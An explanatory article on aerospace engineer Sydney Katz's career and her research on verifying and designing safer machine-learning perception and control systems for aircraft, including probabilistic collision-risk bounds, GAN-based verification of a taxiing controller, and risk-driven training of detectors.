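# Sydney M. Katz: Career and Work on the Safety of Autonomous Systems

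## Who is Sydney Katz, and what has her career been?

Sydney Michelle Katz is an aerospace engineer who works on methods for showing that autonomous systems, especially aircraft that rely on machine learning, are safe enough to use. She earned her doctorate at Stanford University in 2023 and then became a postdoctoral researcher there. She teaches a Stanford course on validating safety-critical systems and is chief technology officer of Valgo, a start-up she co-founded in 2025 to estimate the risk of autonomous trucks and robots for insurers.

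### Career

Katz did her graduate work in aeronautics and astronautics, in the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL). She defended her thesis, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (2023), on 26 April 2023. It combines two studies on designing safer perception systems with two on proving that such systems behave safely. The slides from her defense, which have the same title, end with a list of ten papers going back to 2019.

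She stayed in the laboratory after her doctorate. An undated webinar page from the Stanford Engineering Center for Global & Online Education, *AI Safety*, lists her as a postdoctoral researcher at SISL and as a speaker on building safety cases in aviation, autonomous driving and finance. Her entry in Stanford's course catalogue, *Sydney Michelle Katz*, lists her as teaching "Validation of Safety Critical Systems" in the winter quarter, under both an aeronautics and a computer science course number. The catalogue's latest academic year is 2025–2026.

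Katz went on to Valgo, a company that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator took into its Winter 2026 batch. Y Combinator's *Valgo* page lists three founders: Katz, Robert Moss as chief executive and Jon Qian, an actuary, as president. It also lists industry experience for Katz at Reliable Robotics, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and NASA, without dates or job titles.

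Sources differ on her present post. In October 2026, the Stanford Center for AI Safety's staff page, *Our People*, still listed her as a postdoctoral scholar working on "verification of autonomous systems". Y Combinator describes her as Valgo's chief technology officer and a Stanford lecturer. She could hold all three posts, but the Stanford page also lists Moss as a postdoctoral scholar although he runs Valgo. Either both founders have kept their appointments or the centre has not updated its list. Katz is not a professor, as she does not appear on the centre's lists of directors and affiliated faculty.

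### Collaborators, and another Katz

Mykel Kochenderfer directs SISL, is an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics, and is one of three faculty co-directors of the Center for AI Safety. He supervised Katz's thesis and co-authored all ten papers on her list.

Three other researchers appear repeatedly in Katz's thesis work. Kyle Julian had analysed neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance with Kochenderfer, then joined Katz on a study that added probabilities to that kind of analysis. Christopher Strong worked on the same study and later led the development of ZoPE, a fast optimiser for neural networks with few inputs, with Katz as a co-author. Anthony Corso shared first authorship with Katz and Strong on a paper about verifying controllers that steer by camera images, and with Katz alone on a paper about training perception systems to avoid their most dangerous errors.

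Moss, the chief executive of Valgo, wrote his Stanford doctoral thesis in computer science on algorithms for validating safety-critical systems. Before that, he spent seven years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, on the core team behind the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. Valgo credits him and Katz in its launch post with writing a textbook on validation and teaching the Stanford course.

Sydney Katz is a different researcher from Guy Katz, who was first author of Reluplex, a 2017 method for verifying deep neural networks. The two are easy to confuse because Julian and Kochenderfer also co-authored Reluplex. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), which Sydney Katz wrote with six colleagues, cites Reluplex under "G. Katz".

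### The basic terms, in one aircraft encounter

In her defence, Katz used the example of two aircraft on converging paths to explain the purpose of her work. Engineers call the aircraft under study the ownship and the other one the intruder. A camera on the ownship takes a picture. A **perception system**, typically a neural network, uses the picture to estimate the state of the world, such as the intruder's distance and height. A **controller** uses that estimate to choose an action, here an order to climb or descend. Both aircraft move, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle, called the **closed loop**, repeats. In the notation of the slides, the perception system f produces an estimate ŝ = f(o) from the observation o, the controller g chooses an action u = g(ŝ), and the environment T determines what happens next.

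An engineer checking the controller might require that when the intruder is above and both aircraft are flying level, "the ownship should always descend." This is an open-loop property, so the engineer can test it by giving the controller one situation at a time and checking its output, without knowing what the aircraft does afterwards.

People care about the property on Katz's next slide, "The aircraft should not collide," rather than about descending for its own sake. A controller could issue a single stray "climb" in a long run of "descend" orders and still pass the intruder at a comfortable distance. Another could follow the rule perfectly and still collide, because the intruder stopped flying level and the rule no longer applied. No single output can satisfy or violate the collision property, since it depends on how the whole loop runs over time. Judging a component by the behavior of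 the whole loop is called closed-loop analysis, the phrase in her thesis title.

**Verification** means proving mathematically that a model of the system satisfies a stated property for every case in a defined set, for instance that no starting position within certain bounds leads to a collision. **Safety validation** is the broader work of gathering evidence that a system will behave safely in use, through simulation and statistics as well as proof. A proof covers every case in the set but holds only for the model, while a simulation can be far more detailed but tests only some cases.

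Machine learning makes both harder. One of the defence slides shows a small neural network written out as ordinary algebra. The network has a single input and only ten hidden units, but the formula fills more than ten lines with nested terms. Nobody could tell from the formula what the network will do, and a network that processes images is vastly larger.

Reasoning about the loop also requires a model of how it changes over time. Katz often uses a **Markov decision process (MDP)**, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ that sets the weight of later rewards. An MDP assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the modeller has to include any relevant history in the state.

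### Learning from an expert's choices

Her first listed paper dealt with the lack of data for validating collision avoidance systems in urban air mobility, the planned use of small aircraft for flights over cities. Engineers assess these systems by simulating close encounters, and each simulation needs an encounter model, a probabilistic description of how aircraft behave near one another. The model for crewed aircraft, which Kochenderfer had helped to build, drew on nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States, with almost 400,000 encounters. No such data existed for urban air mobility because the aircraft were not yet in service.

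Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, proposed using an expert's judgement instead. Experts may struggle to write down what makes a landing look realistic, or to fly a perfect example, but they can pick the more realistic of two sets of landings. The method infers a reward function from a series of such choices and uses it to generate as many landings as a simulation needs. Anne-Claire Le Bihan worked at A³, an Airbus unit that supported the research.

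The landing is modelled as an MDP. Its state records altitude (50 values), vertical rate (4), ground speed (15) and the previous action (16), which makes 48,000 states in all. At each step the aircraft chooses one of 16 combinations of vertical and horizontal acceleration. The state includes the previous action because the reward function penalises jerk, a change in acceleration, which can't be calculated without the last acceleration.

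Katz and colleagues built the reward function from five terms and set two of them by hand. One is a reward of 10,000 for landing, so that the expert doesn't spend time judging flights that never land. The other is a small penalty for flying backwards, which the simulated aircraft did in early tests. The expert's choices determine the relative weights of the other three terms, which penalize jerk, acceleration, and speed within 50 feet of the ground. These weights, written w, are positive and add up to 1.

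Learning then proceeds in rounds:

1. The algorithm holds a large sample of possible weight vectors, spread evenly at the start. It picks two that are both plausible and far apart.
2. For each of the two it solves the MDP by dynamic programming. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state.
3. It flies both policies from the same starting points and shows the expert the two resulting sets of trajectories, A and B.
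4. The expert picks one, and the algorithm revises its sample of weights in the light of the answer.

The fourth step holds the mathematics. If w were the expert's true weights, the chance of choosing A over B would be

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

where R(A) is the average reward that w gives to the trajectories in A. When w scores both sets equally, the chance is one half. When it scores A two points higher, the chance is about 0.88. Bayes' rule multiplies the current probability of each w by the chance it gave to the answer the expert really gave, so weights that predicted the answer well become more probable. Because the formula never reaches 0 or 1, one careless answer cannot rule out the truth.

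Real pilots do not all land alike, so after the last round Katz and colleagues add some randomness to the model. The aircraft chooses each action with a probability that rises with the action's long-run value, and one parameter controls how strongly it favours the best action.

The researchers tested the method without a human expert. They chose a hidden set of weights, had a program answer the questions according to it, and measured how close the method's estimate came. The estimate settled near the hidden weights after about 40 questions, which they thought would take a real expert about 15 minutes. They then made the program give some wrong answers at random. An error rate of 10% did little harm. At 20%, learning slowed but the estimate still came close to the hidden weights, and at 30% the method failed. Random errors are probably more damaging than human ones, since people mostly make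 mistakes when the two options are nearly alike. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a reward function of the form it assumes. It did not test whether the landings would look right to a pilot, whose sense of realism may depend on things other than jerk, acceleration and speed near the ground.

### Letting the data supply a missing feature

That paper identified the choice of features as a difficulty, and Katz returned to it in a study of people using a car simulator. Her co-authors were Erdem Bıyık, Kochenderfer and Amir Maleki, who shared first authorship with her. Earlier research with the same simulator had scored each drive on a few hand-written features and produced much the same reward function for every participant. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz, Maleki and colleagues suspected that the features were too crude to capture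 differences in driving style.

They kept four hand-written features (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding the other car) and added a fifth, which a neural network learned from the driver's choices. The network takes the car's position across the road, distance from the other car, heading and speed, and outputs one number between −1 and 1. The reward at each moment is a weighted sum of the five features, and a trajectory's reward is the total over its length. The formula for the chance of choosing A over B is the same as before. Training adjusts the network and the weights together so that the formula gives a high probability to the trajectories the driver picked.

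The way of choosing questions also came from the 2019 paper. Katz and colleagues showed only trajectories that were the best available under some plausible set of weights, to avoid a practical problem with a rival method, which picks the pair whose answer would be most informative in theory. In one example, that method asked the driver to choose between a car that crashed repeatedly into its neighbour and one that left the road and reversed. The answer would give the algorithm some information, but hardly any about the driver's personal style.

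Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 of these questions, 70 for training and 30 for selecting the best networks. Each then answered a standard set of 75 questions that served as the test. The model predicted the test answers better with the learned feature for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The exception, user 3, was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best, which left little room for improvement.

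This is decent evidence that the network predicts better. It has about 600 adjustable numbers and only 70 answers to learn them from, so it could easily have memorised the training questions, but memorising them would not have helped on the separate test set. However, all 75 pairs came from optimising the hand-written features under random weights, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of driving.

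The researchers also examined the learned features. For user 1, the value peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road, fell close to the other car, and was highest just to that car's left, which they interpreted as a wish to keep up with traffic. The pattern was identical in front of the other car and behind it because the network received the distance between the cars but not which was ahead. When they added an input that showed whether the gap was growing or shrinking, they found that user 1 preferred being in front, though the extra input did not have the same effect for every driver.

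The claim that the method captures personal style has weaker support. With the hand-written features, the best trajectories for the drivers were almost identical, except for user 13's, which began by backing up because that driver had often chosen cars that reversed. The trajectories varied with the learned feature, but that comparison relies on looking at plotted paths, and the drivers did not rate the paths the method produced for them. The new path stayed on the road and avoided a collision for 14 drivers, but not for user 3.

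## How did she try to prove that neural network controllers are safe?

Katz's thesis includes two verification studies that build on **reachability analysis**, which computes a set containing every state a system can reach from given starting states. One study calculates an upper limit on the probability of a near mid-air collision when a neural network issues the climb and descend commands. The other shows that a controller that uses camera images keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway, provided the images come from a generator that imitates the camera.

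### Why a yes-or-no answer was not enough

ACAS X keeps its decisions in a large numeric table, but certified avionics hardware has little storage. A neural network trained to imitate the table takes up about a thousandth of the space and performs comparably in simulation, but engineers can't inspect it entry by entry. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used verification tools to bound what such a network could advise. They then computed every way an encounter could unfold if the aircraft's motion stayed within set limits. They could prove networks safe under those limits, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they loosened them.

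This kind of analysis shows whether a state can be reached but not how likely that is. With loose enough limits, some sequence of accelerations by the two aircraft will probably end in a collision, and the system then counts as unsafe even if that sequence would almost never occur. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Katz, Julian and colleagues still aimed to cover every case but assigned a probability to each action the aircraft might take.

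### How the probability bound works

Their test system was VerticalCAS, open-source software loosely modelled on the part of ACAS X that issues orders to climb or descend. Once a second, a network selects one of nine advisories, from "clear of conflict" to an order to climb or descend at 2,500 feet per minute or more. The state has five variables: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical rates of the two aircraft, the time until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and the previous advisory. A failure is a **near mid-air collision (NMAC)**, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

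The model of the aircraft's motion is random. The intruder accelerates upwards, accelerates downwards or holds its rate with equal probability. The ownship responds to the previous advisory rather than the current one, to represent a short delay. After any advisory to change or limit its vertical rate, it accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

If there were only finitely many states, a standard calculation would give the risk. The probability of an NMAC from one state is the sum, over all possible next states, of the chance of moving there times the probability of an NMAC from there. States that already are NMACs have probability 1, and a computer repeats the sum for every state until the numbers settle. Altitudes and vertical rates vary continuously, however, so Katz and her co-authors cut the state space into boxes called cells and made the calculation cautious enough to hold for every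 point in a box:

1. A verification tool called ReluVal finds every advisory that the network could give somewhere in the cell. Testing sample points would not be enough, since an odd advisory might lie between them.
2. For each advisory and each random outcome, the method computes the region where the aircraft could be one second later. If that region overlaps several cells, the whole probability of the outcome goes to the most dangerous of them.
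3. Dynamic programming then computes the risk of each cell on the assumption that the network gives the worst advisory it could give there.

In symbols, the bound for a cell c is

Pr(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ T(c′ | c, a) Pr(c′)

where A(c) is the set of advisories from the first step, T(c′ | c, a) is the cautious transition probability from the second, and the sum runs over the next cells c′. On her defence slides, Katz wrote the same rule for a single advisory: add up, over the next cells, the probability of reaching each one times the worst risk among the advisories possible there.

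The result is an **overapproximation**, meaning that it may overstate the risk in the model but cannot understate it. A bound of 1 would be correct for any aircraft but useless, so most of the work went into making the bound smaller.

### Why smaller cells help

Some invented numbers show how the bound shrinks. Suppose the aircraft's next cell is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The risk in A is 0.01. In B the network could give either of two advisories, one with a risk of 0.05 and the other with a risk of 0.30. The method has to assume the worse one:

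0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039

Now cut B into two halves that the aircraft is equally likely to enter, and suppose the network gives only the milder advisory in one half and only the worse one in the other:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0265

The aircraft and the network are the same as before. The bound is lower because the method no longer assumes the worse advisory in places where the network would never give it.

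This gain occurs only if different random outcomes lead to the two halves. If a single outcome could put the aircraft in either half, the method would assign the full 0.1 to the worse half, and the bound would stay at 0.039. In that case, splitting the cell that the aircraft starts from helps, because a smaller starting cell leads to a smaller region of possible next states.

Katz and colleagues used small cells only where they were needed. Using tiny cells everywhere would have been simpler, but their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They started with one cell covering everything and split any cell in which the network could give more than one advisory, down to a minimum size, so the small cells ended up along the boundaries where the advice changes. Before each call to ReluVal, they ran the network at the corners of the cell. If the advisories at the corners differed,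 the cell needed splitting anyway, so they could skip the call. Selective splitting took about 11 minutes for the full problem, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid.

They also split cells during the dynamic programming wherever one outcome could lead to cells with very different risks. They tried the steps on a reduced problem in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. The bounds below are for the most dangerous starting cell in the slice they examined, 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

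| Where the method splits cells | Cells | Bound on NMAC probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only where the advice changes | 340,000 | 1.0 |
| Also where risks after one outcome differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 1.0 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.1 | 2.3 million | 0.372 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 0.0305 |
| Also where risks of possible advisories differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 0.0268 |

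A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million of them. After the first round of splitting had dealt with the imprecision in the network's advice, almost all the remaining imprecision came from uncertainty about where the aircraft would go next.

### What the bound means for an encounter

On the full problem, the bound 40 seconds out was 0.0473 when both aircraft start in level flight. The highest bound for any starting state was 0.0605, with both aircraft descending fast and the intruder about 660 feet below. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores, and the researchers expected more computing to tighten the bound.

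The 6% chance of a near collision applies to the worst starting cell, in an encounter where the aircraft are already 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation, with a deliberately pessimistic model of the pilot. It is not an accident rate. The figure would need recalculating if real pilots responded more slowly than the model assumes, or if intruders accelerated harder.

The team compared the bound with estimates from 1,000 random simulations at each of various starting points and from the standard calculation applied to the original table. For level flight, the bound was never below either estimate and stayed close to both as the time to loss of separation grew. Early in the project, the method also exposed a bounds error in how the team had generated the network's policy, which they thought would have been easy to overlook.

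### Turning a camera image into four numbers

The first method suits controllers with a handful of inputs. Katz told her thesis audience that it does not suit controllers that use a camera, because a camera produces too many inputs and the set of plausible inputs is not well defined.

The taxiing controller in her second study takes an image of only 8 by 16 pixels, but that still gives it 128 inputs. Dividing two state variables into 128 intervals each produces 16,384 cells, while dividing each of 128 pixels into dark and light ranges produces more than 10³⁸. Even with unlimited computing, someone would have to specify which of those images the camera might produce, and no formula separates pictures of a runway from visual noise.

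Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the problem by asking how much noise could be added to a given image before the network failed to tolerate it. That leaves out changes such as different lighting or skid marks, which alter many pixels in a coordinated way. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a second neural network to stand in for the camera.

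They used a **generative adversarial network (GAN)**, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Here the generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two latent variables. The latent variables have no fixed meaning and account for whatever else changes in the picture, such as how much of a painted centreline dash is in view.

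The generator outputs 128 pixels, the same number the controller takes as input, so the researchers connected them into a single network with four inputs and a steering angle as output. They could then prove properties of this network without specifying a set of images. Most verification tools could handle only simple network layers, so the team trained a large generator of the usual kind, then a smaller, simpler one to copy its output.

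### The taxiing experiment

The simulated aircraft was a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan moving at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing. The team collected 10,000 images in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all from one 200-metre stretch of a runway at Grant County International Airport. The controller estimated the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ from each image, and set the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. Katz and her co-authors tested whether the aircraft always stayed on the runway and whether the controller guided it towards the centre.

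For each of the 16,384 cells, they needed the smallest and largest steering angles the joined network could produce over every position and heading in the cell and every allowed value of the latent variables. *ZoPE* (Strong, Katz and colleagues, 2021) described an optimiser for this kind of search. It encloses the possible values at each layer of the network in a zonotope, a box that has been stretched and skewed. Linear steps turn one zonotope into another exactly. The network's other operation replaces negative numbers with zero, and where a value could be either positive or negative, the optimiser enlarges the zonotope so that it still contains every possible result.

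The last zonotope gives a lower bound on the true minimum, and running the network once at the centre of the input region gives an upper bound. ZoPE then halves the region and repeats, discarding any part that cannot contain the minimum, until the two bounds nearly meet. It solved 25 such problems on the taxiing network in 13.5 seconds, while the fastest version of a standard method took 1,171 seconds. The speed depends on having few inputs to divide, which joining the two networks achieves.

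The researchers used the steering range for each cell and the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could enter next. For the first property, they worked backwards from the runway's edges, 10 metres either side of the centreline, and marked every cell from which the aircraft might reach them. The remaining cells are provably safe, and they include every starting position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. The unproven cells on the runway lie near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it would probably run off before it could turn.

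For the second property, they worked forwards from every position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. The set of states the aircraft could reach shrank towards the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds. After that the set cannot grow again, so the aircraft stays near the centre for as long as it taxis.

### Images the generator cannot make

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. If the real camera shows something else, such as a wet runway or another aircraft, the proof doesn't apply. Katz and colleagues stated this limit and measured how well the generator covers the real images. For each training image, they computed the closest image that the generator could make from the same position and heading. Recall is the share of training images with a match within a chosen distance.

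The check distinguished a good generator from a bad one. Katz and her colleagues had trained a second small generator by the adversarial method, and it produced only views between the centreline dashes. It scored clearly worse than the generator used in the proof, whose largest error was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

This test is sensible but leaves three gaps. The comparison used the images that had trained the generator, so it measured how well the generator had learned those images, not how well they represent a runway. All the data came from one stretch in a simulator, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. Images with similar pixels can also lead the controller to steer differently. A real image usually differs a little from its nearest generated match, and the proof does not bound the effect of that difference on the controller's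 output. ZoPE can in principle cover this difference by allowing a set of disturbances between the generator and the controller, but Strong and colleagues expected the running time to scale poorly with the size of that set.

The team also narrowed the set of images after seeing the first verification results, which calls for caution. They found that the generator often made flawed images near the limits of the latent variables, so they cut the variables' range from ±1 to ±0.8. Removing unrealistic images is reasonable, and the change barely reduced recall.

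### What later work changed

Later researchers have mostly improved the calculation without resolving the difference between generated images and real camera images. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, found two reasons why the taxiing proof overestimated the set of states the aircraft could reach. The original method combined the extreme steering angles in a cell with the extreme positions and headings, even where the two could not occur together. It also rounded the result up to whole cells after every step. They tracked how steering depends on the state and analysed two steps at a time, which cut the final reachable set from 661 cells to 240. They also analysed an emergency braking system with 24 times as many pixels, for which they found the original method ineffective. They noted that safety with a generator does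 not guarantee safety in the real world.

A second problem was that the method proved less when the controller updated more often. Katz's controller updated its steering once a second, and engineers would normally expect faster updates to improve control. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, adapted her method to higher rates. The share of the state space they could verify fell from 90% at one update a second to 76% at ten and 0% at a hundred. The aircraft barely moves in a hundredth of a second, but the method still rounds up to whole cells, and the errors accumulate over many more steps.

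To fix this, they treated the steering as continuous and replaced the network in each cell with a simple linear formula plus a margin of error. That brought the verified share back to 84%. However, the result is a proof only if the network stays within the margins, and existing tools could not determine whether it did for about 80% of the cells. In a few of the other cells, the network slightly exceeded the margin. The researchers widened the margins by 10% and got a verified share of 83%, but most of the checks remained unresolved.

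In December 2025, Geng, Li and colleagues at the University of Florida argued in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that because the latent variables have no physical meaning, researchers must give them wide ranges, and the proof then has to cover far more images than the camera produces. Their replacement model makes exactly one image for each state. They trained it to match the real image, especially in the parts that affect the controller, and to make the controller act as it would on the real image. Across four simulated tasks, including braking and balancing a pole on a cart, its images matched the simulated camera's more closely than a GAN's did, and the bounds on how safely the system met its requirements were 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

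Those bounds still apply only to the stand-in for the camera. Geng and colleagues also did not test their approach on the taxiing problem, where it would face a difficulty that Katz's latent variables were meant to handle. Two photographs taken at the same distance from the centreline and the same heading can differ, because the painted dashes move through the picture as the aircraft rolls forward. A model that makes one image per state would have to leave out that variation or take the aircraft's position along the runway as another input.

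## How did she make perception systems safer by design?

Verification starts from a finished network, but the other two studies in Katz's thesis deal with an earlier stage, when engineers are still training the perception system or deciding how good it has to be. Katz stated the idea behind both studies on a defence slide: "Not all perception errors will have an equal effect on closed-loop performance."

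A pendulum balanced upright shows why. A motor at the pivot can push the pendulum either way, and a perception system estimates its angle from camera images. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, to the right. If the estimate is 0.2 radians too high, the controller still pushes the pendulum back towards upright, but if it is 0.2 too low, the pendulum appears upright, so the controller does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling.

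Engineers usually train a perception system to keep its errors small on average, which treats those two mistakes as equally bad. According to a chapter of a Caltech thesis, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, the usual test scores have the same flaw because they ignore what the whole system has to achieve.

### Putting a number on an error

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculated the harm that a given error does in a given state:

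1. They replace the perception system with an error model, π(ε | s), which gives the probability of each error ε when the true state is s. The controller g then receives s + ε, and the calculation needs no images.
2. They treat the loop as an MDP in which the error takes the place of the action. The chance of reaching the next state s′ is T(s′ | s, g(s + ε)). A cost function marks the bad outcomes, such as a pendulum that ends far from upright.
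3. They compute Z(s, ε), the total future cost if error ε occurs now and later errors follow the model. Z is random, and ordinary dynamic programming would give only its average. They use a version that keeps the probability of each of a fixed list of costs.
4. They define the risk of the error, ρ(s, ε), as the **conditional value at risk (CVaR)** of Z(s, ε), which is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

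In an invented example, error A always causes 2 units of harm. Error B causes none in eight of ten equally likely cases and 10 units in the other two. Both errors cause 2 units on average, but CVaR, taken here as the average over the worst fifth of cases, is 2 for A and 10 for B. A designer who worries about rare disasters should therefore work harder to prevent B.

A parameter α sets the fraction: CVaR averages the worst 1 − α of outcomes, so the worst fifth corresponds to α = 0.8. At α = 0 it is the plain average, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst case. Corso and colleagues write the definition as

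CVaR(X) = E[X | X ≥ VaR(X)]

where VaR(X) is the smallest cost x for which the probability of a cost of x or less is at least α. This matches the worst-fraction average when costs vary continuously. It needs care in the invented example, where the threshold for error B comes out at 0 and would admit all ten cases. There, one has to average the worst two cases directly.

Corso and colleagues had a second reason for looking at bad outcomes. They needed the risk function to train the perception system, but the error model had to describe a system they had not yet trained. CVaR makes the risk estimate more cautious in case the real errors are worse than the model predicts. This protection is partial because CVaR only gives more weight to unlucky runs of errors that the model can already produce. If the model assigns zero probability to some kind of error, no choice of α will account for that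 error happening later in the run.

### Two uses for the risk function

The researchers used the risk function to change how the network learns. Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures the size of its errors. They added a term for risk:

new loss = usual loss + λρ(s, ŝ − s)

Here ŝ is the network's estimate, so ŝ − s is its error, and λ sets the weight of the risk term. The usual loss pushes every error towards zero. The risk term pushes any remaining errors in the less harmful direction, for example towards overestimating the pendulum's lean. In a state where every error is equally risky, the risk term has no effect on training.

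They also used the risk function to choose the training data. Each state gets a weight,

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

which is the risk of the worst possible error minus the risk of no error. States with a high weight appear more often in the training set. A pendulum that is already certain to fall is in a very dangerous state, but its weight is low because a perfect estimate would not save it. The weight is high where a good estimate decides the outcome.

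Both changes helped on the pendulum. The researchers counted how many steps passed before the pendulum leaned more than 45 degrees, up to a limit of 500. With 10,000 noisy training images, the risk term raised the average from 234 steps to 492. With only 50 training examples, choosing them by weight raised the average from 152 steps to 500. These are the best results from five values of α. The worst were 391 steps with the risk term and 273 with the chosen data, still above the baselines. Corso and colleagues found that performance dropped when α was too high, probably because a designer who always assumes the worst will see failure as inevitable, so accurate estimates seem to make no difference.

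Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) later pursued the same goal with a different method in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*. They turned formal safety rules into scores, which they used as rewards to fine-tune a perception model that already worked. Their models were also safer than the baselines in simulation.

### The aircraft experiment

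The main test was a camera system that detects other aircraft. A network based on YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, draws a box around an intruder in the image, and the ownship then obtains the intruder's position electronically. Only missed intruders therefore affect collision risk, so ε is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. False alarms cause needless manoeuvres, but the researchers left them out of the risk calculation.

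To build the error model, Katz and her colleagues ran the baseline detector on 10,000 images and modeled the probability of detection as a function of the intruder's relative altitude and the time left before the aircraft lost horizontal separation. The highest weights went to states with just enough time left to avoid a collision if the detector found the intruder. The weight was low when a collision was moments away, because detection would come too late.

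They trained three networks with each of four methods, using 10,000 X-Plane 11 images per network. They then tested each network in 1,000 simulated encounters, nearly head-on and in straight lines, that would all end in an NMAC if the ownship did nothing. In this study, an NMAC meant coming within 100 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically. They also measured precision (the share of detections that were real aircraft) and recall (the share of aircraft detected) on a separate set of 1,000 images.

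| Training method | NMACs compared with baseline | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk term in the loss | Slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Training data chosen by risk | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

The 37% reduction is relative to the baseline detector on these encounters, so it doesn't measure how often aircraft would collide in service. Recall barely changed, which is more telling. The safer networks were better at detecting aircraft when detection mattered, without detecting many more overall or raising more false alarms.

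Part of the gain may come from how the researchers chose speeds and headings for the training images, rather than from the risk weights. For the risk-weighted images, they drew aircraft speeds and relative headings from the same ranges as in the test encounters, while the baseline's images showed intruders at random positions and orientations. The risk-weighted images would therefore have looked more like the test even without the weights. The study did not include a detector trained on images with the test's speeds and headings but without the weights, which would have separated the two effects. The pendulum result does not have this problem.

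The approach can be criticized for relying on an error model and a simulator. The error model is the smaller concern because the final test used the real networks on rendered images. A poor error model could have made the training ineffective, but it could not have inflated the test results. The simulator produced both the training and test images, so the experiment does not show whether the gain would hold with real cameras and real skies. Corso and colleagues stated that their method does not guarantee safety and that systems designed with it still need further testing and validation.

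Another limit they named is the assumption that each error depends only on the current state. Many practical systems combine a series of images to track an aircraft, so an early mistake affects later estimates. Katz listed this dependence on history as future work in her thesis defence.

### How good does the camera have to be?

An engineer who is choosing a camera, or a regulator who is writing a standard, needs a requirement for the perception system itself. A wider field of view catches more intruders and a longer detection range gives more time to act, but both have costs. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, looked for every combination of such characteristics that keeps the risk acceptable. In symbols, they wanted the set

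I = {η | P(η) < γ}

where η is a list of performance characteristics, P(η) is the probability of failure with those characteristics, and γ is the highest probability that the designer will accept.

The simple way to find the set is to lay a grid over the possible settings and run thousands of simulations at each point. For a pendulum, where the two characteristics were the typical errors in angle and speed, Katz and colleagues used a 21-by-21 grid and ran 10,000 simulations at each point, or 4.41 million in all. They did this once to get a reference answer, then tried to reach it with far fewer simulations. The faster methods all mark a setting as safe only when it has more than a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

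A **Gaussian process** is a statistical model that estimates a curve or surface from a few measured points by assuming that nearby points have similar values. It can therefore estimate the risk of settings that nobody has simulated and show where those estimates are uncertain. But used this way, it needs a fixed number of simulations at each point it measures, even where a few would be enough.

**Threshold bandits** avoid that waste. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. Each setting corresponds to a machine, and each simulation to one pull of its arm. After every simulation, the algorithm picks the next setting, favouring those that look safe or that it has hardly tried, and it stops testing a setting once it has enough evidence. With γ = 0.1, the formula that Katz and colleagues used accepts a setting after 28 simulations without a failure. Settings close to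 the limit need far more simulations. However, the algorithm learns about each setting separately, so 1,000 successes at one setting provide no information about the setting next to it.

Katz and colleagues combined the two in a method they called smoothing bandits. It runs one simulation at a time, as a bandit algorithm does, but also counts each result partly towards neighbouring settings. Ten successes at one setting might count as eight at the next and three at one further away.

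| Method on the pendulum | Simulations needed to find most of the safe set |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 5,000 |
| Threshold bandit | 5,000 |
| Smoothing bandit | 500 |

Near the edge of the safe set, where risk changes quickly, sharing successes from a safe setting can make an unsafe neighbour look safe. After 2,000 simulations, the smoothing bandit had wrongly marked two settings as safe. After 5,000, the plain bandit had made one such mistake and the Gaussian process none. Katz and colleagues therefore added a step that estimates from the results how far to share each setting's results. The method shares less where the failure probability changes abruptly.

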